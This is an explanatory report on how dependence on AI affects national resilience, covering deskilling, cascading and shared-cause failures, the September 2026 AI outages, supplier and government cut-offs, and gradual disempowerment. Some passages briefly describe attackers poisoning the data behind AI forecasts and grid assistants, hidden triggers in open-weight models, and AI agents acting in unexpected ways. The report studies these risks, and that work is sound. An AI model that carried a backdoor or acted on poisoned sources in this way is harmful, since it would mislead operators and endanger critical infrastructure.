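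These percentages are illustrative, and the evidence on trainee endoscopists suggests that newcomers may do much better. But if newcomers do learn less, studies of experienced staff will detect only the first small drop in skill. Recovery would also become harder as the veterans who could teach the old methods retired. *Flight rules for clinical AI* regards never-skilling and mis-skilling as a more fundamental concern than deskilling for young clinicians, and suggests that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence.

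Most data on AI use would not reveal a decline in skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current records mainly show how people use skills they already have. One of its main examples, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant and finds use concentrated among skilled professionals. Researchers can use such records to see whether a trained engineer is working faster, but not whether a future engineer is learning the job. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

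To find out, a government could test every few years how well people in essential professions work without AI, and compare newcomers with people who trained before it arrived. It would also need to measure how long each group takes to return to an acceptable standard. Sánchez similarly recommends measuring doctors' performance with and without AI.

Student numbers are a less direct and more ambiguous sign of skill loss. Falling enrolment in computing degrees, for example, could leave a country with fewer people who can repair or replace software after an AI fails. But students who avoid computing may train as nurses or electricians, who would also be useful in an outage. Enrolment figures also don't measure what the remaining students are learning. A smaller class that can find errors in code by hand might be a better fallback than a larger one that has always relied on AI to find them.

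## How does a failure spread from one sector to others?

Failures reach other sectors in two ways. In a cascading failure, one system stops and takes down others that need its output, as when a blackout stops water pumps. In a common-cause failure, several systems stop together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. AI could make both more likely, because many organisations rent the same few models and connect them to equipment that used to run separately. There is little evidence of real cascades that began with AI, so most of what follows comes from theory, mathematical models, failures of ordinary software, and one morning in September 2026 when three AI services had trouble at the same time.

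### Accidents that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are. Jackson (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND.

The accidents Perrow describes require complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways their designers did not expect. For example, two failures might combine to start a fire and silence the fire alarm. Engineers can test each part of a plant, but nobody can test all the combinations, since 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

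Accidents in a complex system become serious when the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that its processes run fast, staff can't stop them or isolate the failed parts, and no other method will keep production going. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to sort out a problem. In a tightly coupled plant, trouble spreads before anyone understands it, and operators who misread the problem can make it worse. Another alarm may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

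Jackson expects AI to worsen both conditions. Companies are adding AI agents, programs that act on their own, to already complex systems, and agents can act faster than people can check. Jackson also points out that, unlike in Perrow's accidents, nothing has to break. An agent may follow instructions that seemed clear and still do something unexpected that causes a failure elsewhere. In one of Jackson's examples, an agent mistakenly orders a part thousands of times instead of once. If the supplier's software then reserved all its stock for that customer, other factories could run short.

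Jackson concludes that governments should plan for "normal AI accidents". The forecast rests on analogy, and Jackson accepts that AI incidents so far have cost fairly little and have mostly hurt the organisations that caused them. Perrow's theory is also a poor guide to how often accidents happen. Airliners are complex and their crews have little time in an emergency, yet fatal crashes are rare. The theory is more useful for finding places where a small fault could grow, such as a pumping station where AI acts within seconds and staff cannot disconnect it.

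Companies may do too little to stop failures from spreading. Jackson recalls a concern from infrastructure research after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a business may not pay to protect itself if trouble can still reach it through a careless neighbour. If so, a government would have to coordinate protection or require it.

### Four kinds of link

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). They called a link that runs both ways an interdependency (Petit and Lewis, 2015). The table pairs their examples, which a Penn State World Campus course reprints, with examples that involve AI.

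| Kind of link | What connects the systems | Example from 2001 | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs materials or energy from the other | A railway and a coal-fired power station supply each other | A data centre that runs AI needs electricity and cooling water |
| Cyber | One needs information from the other | Computers manage the flow of railway wagons | A grid operator plans tomorrow's generation from an AI forecast |
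| Geographic | Both are in the same place | A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under one bridge | Two AI companies use computers in the same city |
| Logical | People's decisions | Cheap petrol brings more holidaymakers onto the roads | Users of a failed chatbot switch to a rival and overload it |

Logical links get the least attention. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts put them in a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely include them in assessments. A government that mapped only cables, pipes and data connections would miss the risk that worried shoppers empty supermarket shelves during a disruption.

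*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that AI adds links between pieces of software that the older scheme doesn't fully capture. In one example, an attacker corrupts the data behind an AI forecast of electricity demand. The operator then schedules the wrong amount of generation, protective switches disconnect equipment, and the outage spreads. Physical failures may take hours to spread, which gives staff time to respond, but software can pass on a bad decision as fast as it runs.

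A failure that nobody notices can also spread. Thapa and colleagues describe a grid operator whose AI assistant looks up answers in manuals and maintenance records. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools reuse the false information, so engineers who investigate the fault may find several systems giving the same wrong answer.

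Both examples are scenarios. Thapa and colleagues included 226 sources in their review, of which only 23 dealt with failures that spread between systems and 157 with new abilities for attack and defence. They say the evidence on AI cascades is sparse, partly because cascades are hard to observe.

### Why two connected networks can collapse suddenly

Physicists study cascades with networks of nodes and links, such as power stations and the lines between them. In the simplest model, researchers remove nodes at random and assume that a remaining node works only if it still belongs to the main connected cluster.

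Suppose each node has k links on average, placed at random, and a share p of the nodes survives. If we follow the links outward from a surviving node, each node we reach leads to about pk new surviving nodes. If pk is greater than 1, the cluster of connected nodes keeps growing until it spans much of the network. If pk is less than 1, the cluster soon stops growing, so a single network breaks into small, disconnected clusters when p drops below 1/k.

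Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled what happens when two such networks depend on each other. In their example, each power station is paired with one computer that controls it, and neither can work without the other. When a station fails, its computer shuts down. This may cut other computers off from their network, causing their power stations to fail as well. Failures pass back and forth between the two networks until they stop spreading or nothing is left working.

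Two networks that depend on each other collapse when the fraction of nodes remaining drops below about 2.46/k, where k is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, a single network survives until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

In a single network, the share of nodes that still work, P, satisfies P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). In each of two interdependent networks, it satisfies P = p(1 − e^(−kP))². The bracket is squared because a node has to belong to the main cluster in both networks. The table gives the solutions for very large networks with k = 4.

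| Nodes removed | Still working, one network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually, while the pair drops from 31% working to nothing at the threshold. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such research, describes the same contrast. Smaller failures would give an operator little warning, because the pair does almost as well as the single network until it has lost about a fifth of its nodes.

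A single network with a few large hubs, the nodes with many links, usually withstands random failures well because most failures hit minor nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs stop providing this protection when two networks depend on each other, since a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. A large data centre that serves hundreds of customers but takes its power from one substation has this weakness.

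Real infrastructure differs from the model in ways that could make it sturdier. Hospitals have generators and control rooms have batteries, so losing a partner doesn't always stop them at once. A fragment of a power grid can keep running if it contains both generators and customers, but the model would count it as failed. Communications also let operators respond during a cascade, so a new link between two networks can prevent some failures and spread others.

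Other differences make real systems more fragile. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines and may overload them, even if the network is still connected. Damage from storms and attacks also isn't random. *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (2015) concludes that elegant models of this sort can't accurately predict how failures develop in real networks. It proposes a model that separates power generation, transmission and distribution, and separates control centres from equipment that only relays data.

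Two systems that need each other can fail much more abruptly than either would alone, so testing each one separately may make them seem safer than they are. This does not mean that a country's grid should be expected to collapse when it has lost 39% of its power stations.

### One flaw in three suppliers

A hospital might try to protect itself by using three AI suppliers. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year.

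Now suppose all three suppliers run in the same data centre, which is down 0.1% of the time and accounts for a tenth of each supplier's downtime. All three are then down together about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Sharing the data centre makes a complete loss about a thousand times more likely.

The hospital could discover this only by looking at when the suppliers failed, because each supplier's overall availability is still 99%. Two independent suppliers would be down together for about 53 minutes a year, but two that share the data centre would be down together for about nine and a half hours. A government could collect records of outage times from suppliers and look for overlaps without knowing anything about their equipment.

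Suppliers can share a model, a software library or a source of training data, so a flaw in one of these can affect all of them. If the flaw causes wrong answers instead of an outage, comparing answers from several suppliers would offer little protection, because they might all make the same mistake. A supplier or government that deliberately cut off access could also affect many customers at once.

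### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that single outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together. The table combines the times and explanations in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

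| Service | Start (Pacific Time) | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| Claude | About 6:30 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | About 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, but more errors later; resolved by 9:55 | A routing error; no cause given for the later errors |

Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates rather than a complete loss of service, so some users could still get through. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage at the time, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

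Claude and Grok failed at about the same time and may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic, which runs Claude, agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. But Anthropic has not said that its problem began there, and it also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

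ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour later. ITPro reports that some users on X suggested people who had lost access to Grok and Claude had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be a logical link of the kind Rinaldi and colleagues described. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which counts against the theory for the first set of errors, though a surge of users might have contributed to the later ones. No company has confirmed a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence.

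By a rough calculation, all three services would rarely be down at once by coincidence. If each were down 1% of the time in outages of three hours, each would have about 29 outages a year, or 88 in total. The other two would both already be down at the start of about one outage in 10,000, so all three would overlap about once in 114 years. With 2% downtime, they would overlap about once in 14 years. These rates are illustrative, but something similar had happened only two years earlier. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that one morning in June 2024, ChatGPT was down from 7:33 to 10:17 Pacific Time, and Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, failed during the same period.

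Both episodes happened early in the Californian working day, when people on the American east coast and in Europe are also at work. Heavy demand then could strain several services at once, even if they share no equipment. The overlaps could instead be chance, since there are many AI services and journalists report the days when several fail.

Which backup a customer chose mattered more than how many they had. Someone who used Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have had trouble with both for about two and three-quarter hours. With ChatGPT in reserve, the overlap would have been between about half an hour and an hour and a half, depending on how long ChatGPT's errors lasted. Either overlap would have been too long for a control room that needed an answer every few minutes, though a hospital that used AI only to draft letters could have waited.

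### What CrowdStrike's faulty update adds

A clearer case of common-cause failure came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries lost systems on the same day. The fault was in ordinary software, not AI. Jackson cites it as an example of how one company's mistake can spread through its customers and cause widespread damage.

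The sectors failed together mainly because they had installed the same product, so a hospital's computers crashed whether or not its bank's did. The crashes affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they led to further failures. For example, an airline's crews and aircraft ended up in the wrong cities, and its flights were still disrupted days later.

Recovery also differed from that of the AI services in September 2026, when the AI companies could repair their own systems and service returned for everyone. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within about 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not restart properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. An organisation with 10,000 such machines would need 2,500 hours to repair them at 15 minutes each, or about a week for 50 technicians working long days.

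An AI model in a supplier's data centre may become unavailable to every customer at once and return for all of them a few hours later. A model inside a pump controller or milking robot keeps working when the internet fails, but a bad update could disable thousands of devices that someone then has to visit and fix. Suppliers can limit this damage by sending an update to a few customers first and checking for problems. That works less well for silent failures, because the first customers may not notice them.

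### AI and the power grid

AI needs electricity, telecommunications and water for cooling, and the companies that supply these are starting to use AI. About a third of EU utility companies already use it in some form. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that data centres' power demand could grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of data-centre capacity.

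At present, AI probably depends on the power grid more than the grid depends on AI. A data centre can't run for long without power, but most grids can still run without AI. This mutual dependence would become dangerous if grid operators came to need AI to balance supply and demand and gave up their older control software. A power failure could then stop the AI, and losing the AI could prolong the power failure.

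Data centres can also disturb the grid directly. The computers in the Colossus 1 data centre can draw 340 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. If a site that size detected a fault and switched to its own generators, the grid would suddenly have 340 megawatts more supply than demand, and operators would have to reduce generation quickly. If several sites used the same protective settings, they might disconnect together.

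The loop matters most after a complete blackout. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that can start without it, such as some hydroelectric stations. They use these to energise nearby lines and start other stations, then reconnect customers in small groups. Supply has to match demand at every step, or the restored section may shut down again. Staff at control rooms, power stations and substations need to talk to one another throughout.

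When systems depend on one another in a loop, they can restart only if at least one of them can start alone. Grid operators plan for this with self-starting power stations and backup communications. That planning could fail if the restart depended on an AI tool, because the tool's data centre might have no power or the network connection to it might be down. Large data centres usually have generators, so the connection may be the weaker point. A data centre in another country would probably escape the blackout, but operators would still need a working connection to reach it.

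Suppose operators can restore power to a region in 8 hours with AI or 14 hours without it, and their communications equipment has batteries for 10 hours. If they lose AI, the batteries run out with four hours of work left, and that work takes much longer because staff can no longer coordinate. Losing AI therefore delays the restart by more than the six-hour difference between the two times. Larger batteries would prevent the extra delay, but planners would know to install them only if someone had timed a restart without AI.

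An AI tool that is still available could also give bad advice. Blackouts of a whole region are rare, so a model learns mostly from ordinary days, when nearly every line and power station is working, and conditions during a restart are very different. Simulated blackouts can supply more training data, but the simulation may leave out the fault that caused the real blackout. Jackson recommends that operators keep a way to rebuild a service without AI, even if it costs more to run.

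### Can AI stop a cascade?

AI may also prevent failures from spreading. A model that monitors thousands of sensors could detect a failing transformer days before a person would, giving engineers time to replace it before it overloads others nearby. Early warning can also help a lot after a failure begins, because cascades tend to grow faster the longer they last.

Suppose one power line fails and the number of failed lines doubles every ten minutes. If staff notice after 40 minutes and need another 20 to contain the problem, 64 lines will have failed by then. If AI alerts them after ten minutes, they can contain it 30 minutes after the first failure, when eight lines have failed. A country might reasonably accept some dependence on AI for a benefit of that size.

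The benefit disappears if staff don't trust the alarm. If they spend 30 minutes checking each alert because earlier ones were false, containment again takes an hour and 64 lines fail. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the time from the start of a fault to its containment, including the time people take to interpret an alert and approve a response. A model's accuracy at detecting faults is not enough to show whether it will limit the spread of a failure.

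Letting AI act without approval saves more time, but it can create new cascades. Thapa and colleagues warn that protective AI systems in the same area may reinforce each other's actions. For example, one system might disconnect a power line to protect it, and its neighbour might treat the resulting surge as a new fault and disconnect another. Together these actions could black out the region, even if each was sensible on its own. Older automatic protection can do this too, but engineers can read its fixed rules and predict how two devices will interact, which is harder with a trained model.

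Whether AI makes cascades rarer or more common will probably depend more on the infrastructure it shares with other systems than on how capable it is. A monitoring model that runs in the same data centre as the control software may fail at the same time and give no warning. A model has much less scope to spread a failure if it runs on separate equipment with its own power supply and needs a person's approval to disconnect more than a few lines. This setup would also cost more, and a utility that had never suffered a cascade might find the expense hard to justify.

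## What power do AI suppliers and their home governments hold over a dependent state?

If a state uses AI over the internet, the supplier can cut off the service within minutes, and the supplier's home government may be able to order it to do so. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including people in allied countries, from using two of Anthropic's models. Other recent disputes involved simple chips, email and cloud services, so they are only partly relevant to AI.

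### Where someone can cut the supply

An AI service needs chips, a data centre to run them in, access to a model, and updates and support. Different companies often control these four layers, sometimes under different governments. Apart from the Pentagon's seven months, the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Layer | How fast a cut would bite | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Months or years for a data centre that already has them; weeks for a factory that builds them into its products | Stockpiles, older chips or another maker |
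| Cloud computing | Minutes to hours | Another cloud company or the state's own computers, after weeks or months of moving data and software |
| Access to a model | Minutes, if the supplier hosts it | A rival model, within hours if staff have already installed and tested it; the Pentagon took about seven months |
| Updates and support | Weeks to years, as faults build up | The state's own engineers or another contractor, if they can get into the software |

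Chips keep working after an embargo begins. If a data centre lost 5% of its chips a year and could buy no more, it would still have 86% of them after three years. Its main problem would be that it couldn't expand or upgrade.

Software keeps running without updates, but nobody fixes the security flaws that attackers find in it. Some products must contact the supplier regularly to confirm their licence, and may stop working soon after the supplier ends support.

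A supplier can also use its power by raising prices, without cutting off service. Suppose a health service pays €20 million a year for an AI system, and switching to an equally good one with the same annual fee would cost €50 million. The supplier could charge an extra €10 million a year, and the health service would need five years to recover the cost of switching.

### Control of a central point

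Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of shared economic networks to coerce others. Large networks tend to develop heavily connected hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can make it hand over information about everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or make it cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

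A government also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give such orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both obtain information from the messaging system that banks use for international transfers and cut other states off from it. On the internet, the US could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off another state. For AI models, it now has export controls, which the June 2026 order relied on.

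For a government that uses AI hosted abroad, being spied on (the panopticon effect) could matter as much as being cut off (the chokepoint effect). An official who asks a model to compare negotiating positions reveals them to anyone who can read the request. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in February 2026 that customers can add their own encryption. Encryption protects stored files, but a hosted model usually needs readable text to produce an answer.

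Companies already watch how customers use their models, often for good reasons. In June 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised European governments that it would track malicious use of its latest AI models and try to block known attackers from its AI products, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. To do that, Microsoft must be able to see what users are doing and refuse them service.

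### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not the advanced chips that run AI. In October 2025 the Dutch government announced that it had taken the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It said that serious governance shortcomings at the company could cause Europe to lose crucial technological knowledge (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). China responded by banning exports of Nexperia's products (Reuters, *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*, 2025).

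The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's headquarters, but a plant in Dongguan, under China's authority, assembled and tested much of the company's output. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said the plant accounted for about 70% of shipments. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) put the share at about half.

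Carmakers felt the shortage within weeks. Honda expected to make 110,000 fewer vehicles at a cost of about ¥150 billion ($969 million), or about $8,800 per lost vehicle, according to Automotive Logistics' *Nexperia issues open letter urging “open dialogue” with China unit*. Honda stopped production in Mexico on 28 October and reduced it in the US and Canada, Automotive Logistics reports. Honda executive Noriya Kaihara blamed the company's reliance on a single supplier for some parts, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. Nissan cut output at its Kyushu plant by 2,300 vehicles over two weeks, while Mercedes-Benz had enough chips for the short term, according to TTNews.

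China's ban was one cause. Another was that Nexperia's Dutch managers stopped sending the Dongguan plant wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, because the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. Each half of the company depended on the other and could hurt it.

The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November after talks with China, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), but the company remained divided. Eight days later, Nexperia said customers were still reporting imminent stoppages. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and had rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia alleges that they disrupted its business by building a separate supply chain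 in China. Wingtech rejects the claims, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

A dispute over AI chips would probably take longer to hurt the companies and agencies that use AI, because their data centres would already have chips. But Nexperia's customers suffered even though neither government was targeting them, and the same could happen to a state whose AI supplier depends on factories in two rival countries.

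### Who disconnected the prosecutor?

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. American companies that serve a person under US sanctions risk severe civil and criminal penalties (Opinio Juris, *Artificial Sanctions*, 2025).

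In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*. JusticeInfo reports that Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft agrees that Khan lost access but denies cutting off the court. It told Danish media that it had been in contact with the ICC "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court. Milward told MPs in 2026 that the ICC had decided to disconnect Khan. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case and asked for a correction, but it still maintains that the ICC made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The ICC declined to comment when heise online reported on the dispute in June 2025.

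According to the Associated Press, Microsoft, an American company, disconnected the International Criminal Court's prosecutor because of US sanctions. Microsoft's account is that the court disconnected him itself, for the same reason. In both accounts, the US government achieved its aim without controlling any of the court's computers.

The court kept its other Microsoft services, so the case shows pressure on one person rather than the loss of a whole system. A wider cutoff would do far more harm, because Microsoft is a key technology partner of the court, which increasingly works with digital evidence.

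A supplier may also act without any government's order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about an Israeli military unit. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Less than five months later, Milward assured MPs that Microsoft "would not have a business for very long" if it willingly cut off customers. The Israeli case suggests that a company can cut off some services to one customer without losing its business, at least when it can give a reason that others accept.

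### The order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening, including Americans, possibly because it had no reliable way to tell users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

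The US order made no exception for close allies such as Canada, Britain and Japan, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos.

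Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026) reports that it had cleared both models by 1 July, after a security review. ENISA waited longer and was testing Mythos 5 by 11 September, after five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

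The order probably did little immediate harm. The two models were so new that few organisations could have come to depend on them, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. An order covering all of a supplier's models would be much more serious, and customers might again get no notice.

There is a good argument for limiting access to a model like Mythos, since it can help attackers as well as defenders find security flaws. But the limits also make some defenders wait longer than others. If approved American companies can search their software for flaws in June and a European agency has to wait until September, attackers who find the same flaws in July will have an easier time attacking European systems. An ally can't make up for that wait by spending more on its own defences unless it can find the flaws some other way.

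### The state as a tenant

*The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), a student essay for a risk prize at the University of Cambridge, argues that governments have become tenants of the cloud companies whose computers they use to govern. A tenant can't inspect or repair the building and can stay only as long as the landlord is willing and able to provide it. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 63% of the world cloud market in 2025, up from about 58% in 2020.

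Commuri describes three levels of exposure to an outage: companies lose money, public services such as tax collection and benefits stop, and the state itself can weaken, because it keeps its legal authority but loses the means to use it. Commuri estimates that major cloud outages put about $55 billion of US output at risk in 2025, up from $20 billion in 2020, and projects $115 billion to $140 billion by 2030. These figures measure activity that relies on the cloud, not expected losses. Commuri also concludes that the risk will double every three years, but the projection implies a doubling every four or five.

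Commuri scores a country's dependence on commercial clouds by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of essential government functions that run on them, the largest provider's share of the government's cloud use, and the difficulty of leaving. A score above 0.5 means critical dependency. India scores 0.06, France 0.12, the United Kingdom 0.27 and Denmark 0.38. Denmark scores highest because its government is highly digital and relies on American providers, while India built its own government cloud. Commuri calls the scores illustrative, and they cover cloud computing in general rather than AI.

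The formula can understate the risk from government orders. Britain's score is 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75, or 0.27. If Britain split its cloud use equally among three American companies, C would fall to 0.33 and the score to 0.16, moving the country from "vulnerable" to "manageable". The lower score would be fair for the risk of a fault at one company. But a single order from the US government could still reach all three, so for that risk C should be 1, which gives a score of 0.49.

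### What each remedy would protect

The EU plans to build AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running models. They can secure the cloud layer only if European companies own and operate them. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels", but Microsoft, as an American company, could still have to switch off services in them. Local data centres may also not provide every service a customer uses. Milward said that 1,800 of the roughly 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were available from within the UK. A gigafactory would also leave Europe dependent on imported chips, and it would be little use in a crisis unless its operators had the right to run a model.

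Open-weight models can fill that last gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Nobody can then switch the copy off from abroad or read what users ask it. The state keeps access to the model but still needs chips and people to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If an advanced AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, the model needs a server with eight such chips, and a country's hospitals would need many of these servers.

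The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. The lag hardly matters for drafting hospital letters, but it could matter a great deal for finding security flaws before an attacker does. China could also stop its companies from publishing new versions, although it couldn't recall those already released. Before using a model, buyers can test it for hidden triggers for as long as they like, but they may not find them all.

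A state that buys AI models and cloud computing from several suppliers is protected if one company fails or stops supplying it. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because it had other American suppliers. A European government with the same suppliers would be protected against a cutoff by Anthropic but not against one ordered by the US government. For that, it would need at least one supplier outside US jurisdiction, and that supplier might still use American chips or rent an American cloud.

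Contracts mainly protect customers from the supplier's own decisions. They can require notice before a service ends, continued updates for a fixed period, and help with moving data. In April 2025 Microsoft also promised to contest any government order to halt its European cloud operations, and to arrange for services to continue if it lost (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). But a contract can't cancel an export ban, and a court case can take months, whereas Anthropic switched its models off on the day it announced the order.

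Customers are safer with software that already runs on their own premises. Milward said one Microsoft product, Azure Local, can run disconnected "over a period of time" for some kinds of work. This gives a government time to find a substitute, but the software will eventually need updates.

### Is self-sufficiency worth the cost?

Milward argued that Britain should focus on using AI quickly rather than copying expensive infrastructure and models. He said the benefits of past industrial revolutions often went to the countries that adopted a technology fastest, not to its inventors. Microsoft would profit if Britain followed this advice, but Commuri, who doesn't sell cloud services, also rejects full independence as impractical for most states. Commuri recommends that governments build their own capacity only for the functions that matter most to their legitimacy.

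Some scholars also doubt that dependence gives one side so much power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, as Farrell and Newman describe their view, hold that global networks make countries depend on one another, have several possible hubs, and become less lopsided over time. Suppliers need customers, and Milward noted that technology is one of America's greatest exports. The June order hurt both Anthropic's American and foreign customers, and the government lifted it within three weeks. According to The News International, French and German intelligence agencies have turned to European companies, so such threats can cost the US business.

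But a supplier and a dependent state rarely need each other equally. If a small country provides 1% of a supplier's revenue, losing that country would barely affect the supplier, while the country could lose a service that all its hospitals use. The government that orders a cut-off also doesn't bear most of the supplier's losses. The International Criminal Court, for example, is a small customer, and no American company would risk criminal penalties to keep it.

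Mutual dependence may do more to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. In the Nexperia dispute, both China and the Netherlands had reasons to settle, but 38 days passed between the Dutch government announcing its order and suspending it. Honda could make up some of its lost production later. A hospital or a power grid could not wait that long, even if both governments were certain to reach a deal.

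The case for self-sufficiency depends on how much of its AI use a state tries to cover. Suppose replacing all foreign AI would cost a country an extra €2 billion a year, and a cut-off would cost it €3 billion. Full replacement would pay for itself only if the chance of a cut-off were above two in three every year. A fallback for hospitals, electricity and payments alone might cost €100 million a year and prevent half the loss, so it would be worth buying if the chance were above about 7%. The smaller fallback would also weaken any threat to cut off the AI, which could help the state in trade negotiations even if nobody carried out the threat.

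## Could a state lose the ability to govern or to take tasks back?

A state could own every chip and model it uses and still be unable to stop using them, because nobody in government could do the work any more. No state seems to have reached that point with AI. The claim that a state might is based mostly on argument, with some evidence from the experience of public agencies that handed work to contractors and later struggled to take it back.

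### Why a state might stop needing its people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply it to the economy, culture and the state. Their argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. States have served people partly because they needed them. People paid taxes, staffed offices, fought in armies and mostly obeyed the law willingly.
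2. AI could do much of this work. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace clerks, police and soldiers.
3. Competition punishes restraint. A state that keeps people in charge may fall behind rivals that hand over more to AI.
4. A state that needs people less has less reason to please them. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and tell them what existing law means.
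5. The economy, culture and the state pull one another along. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that speed up the replacement.
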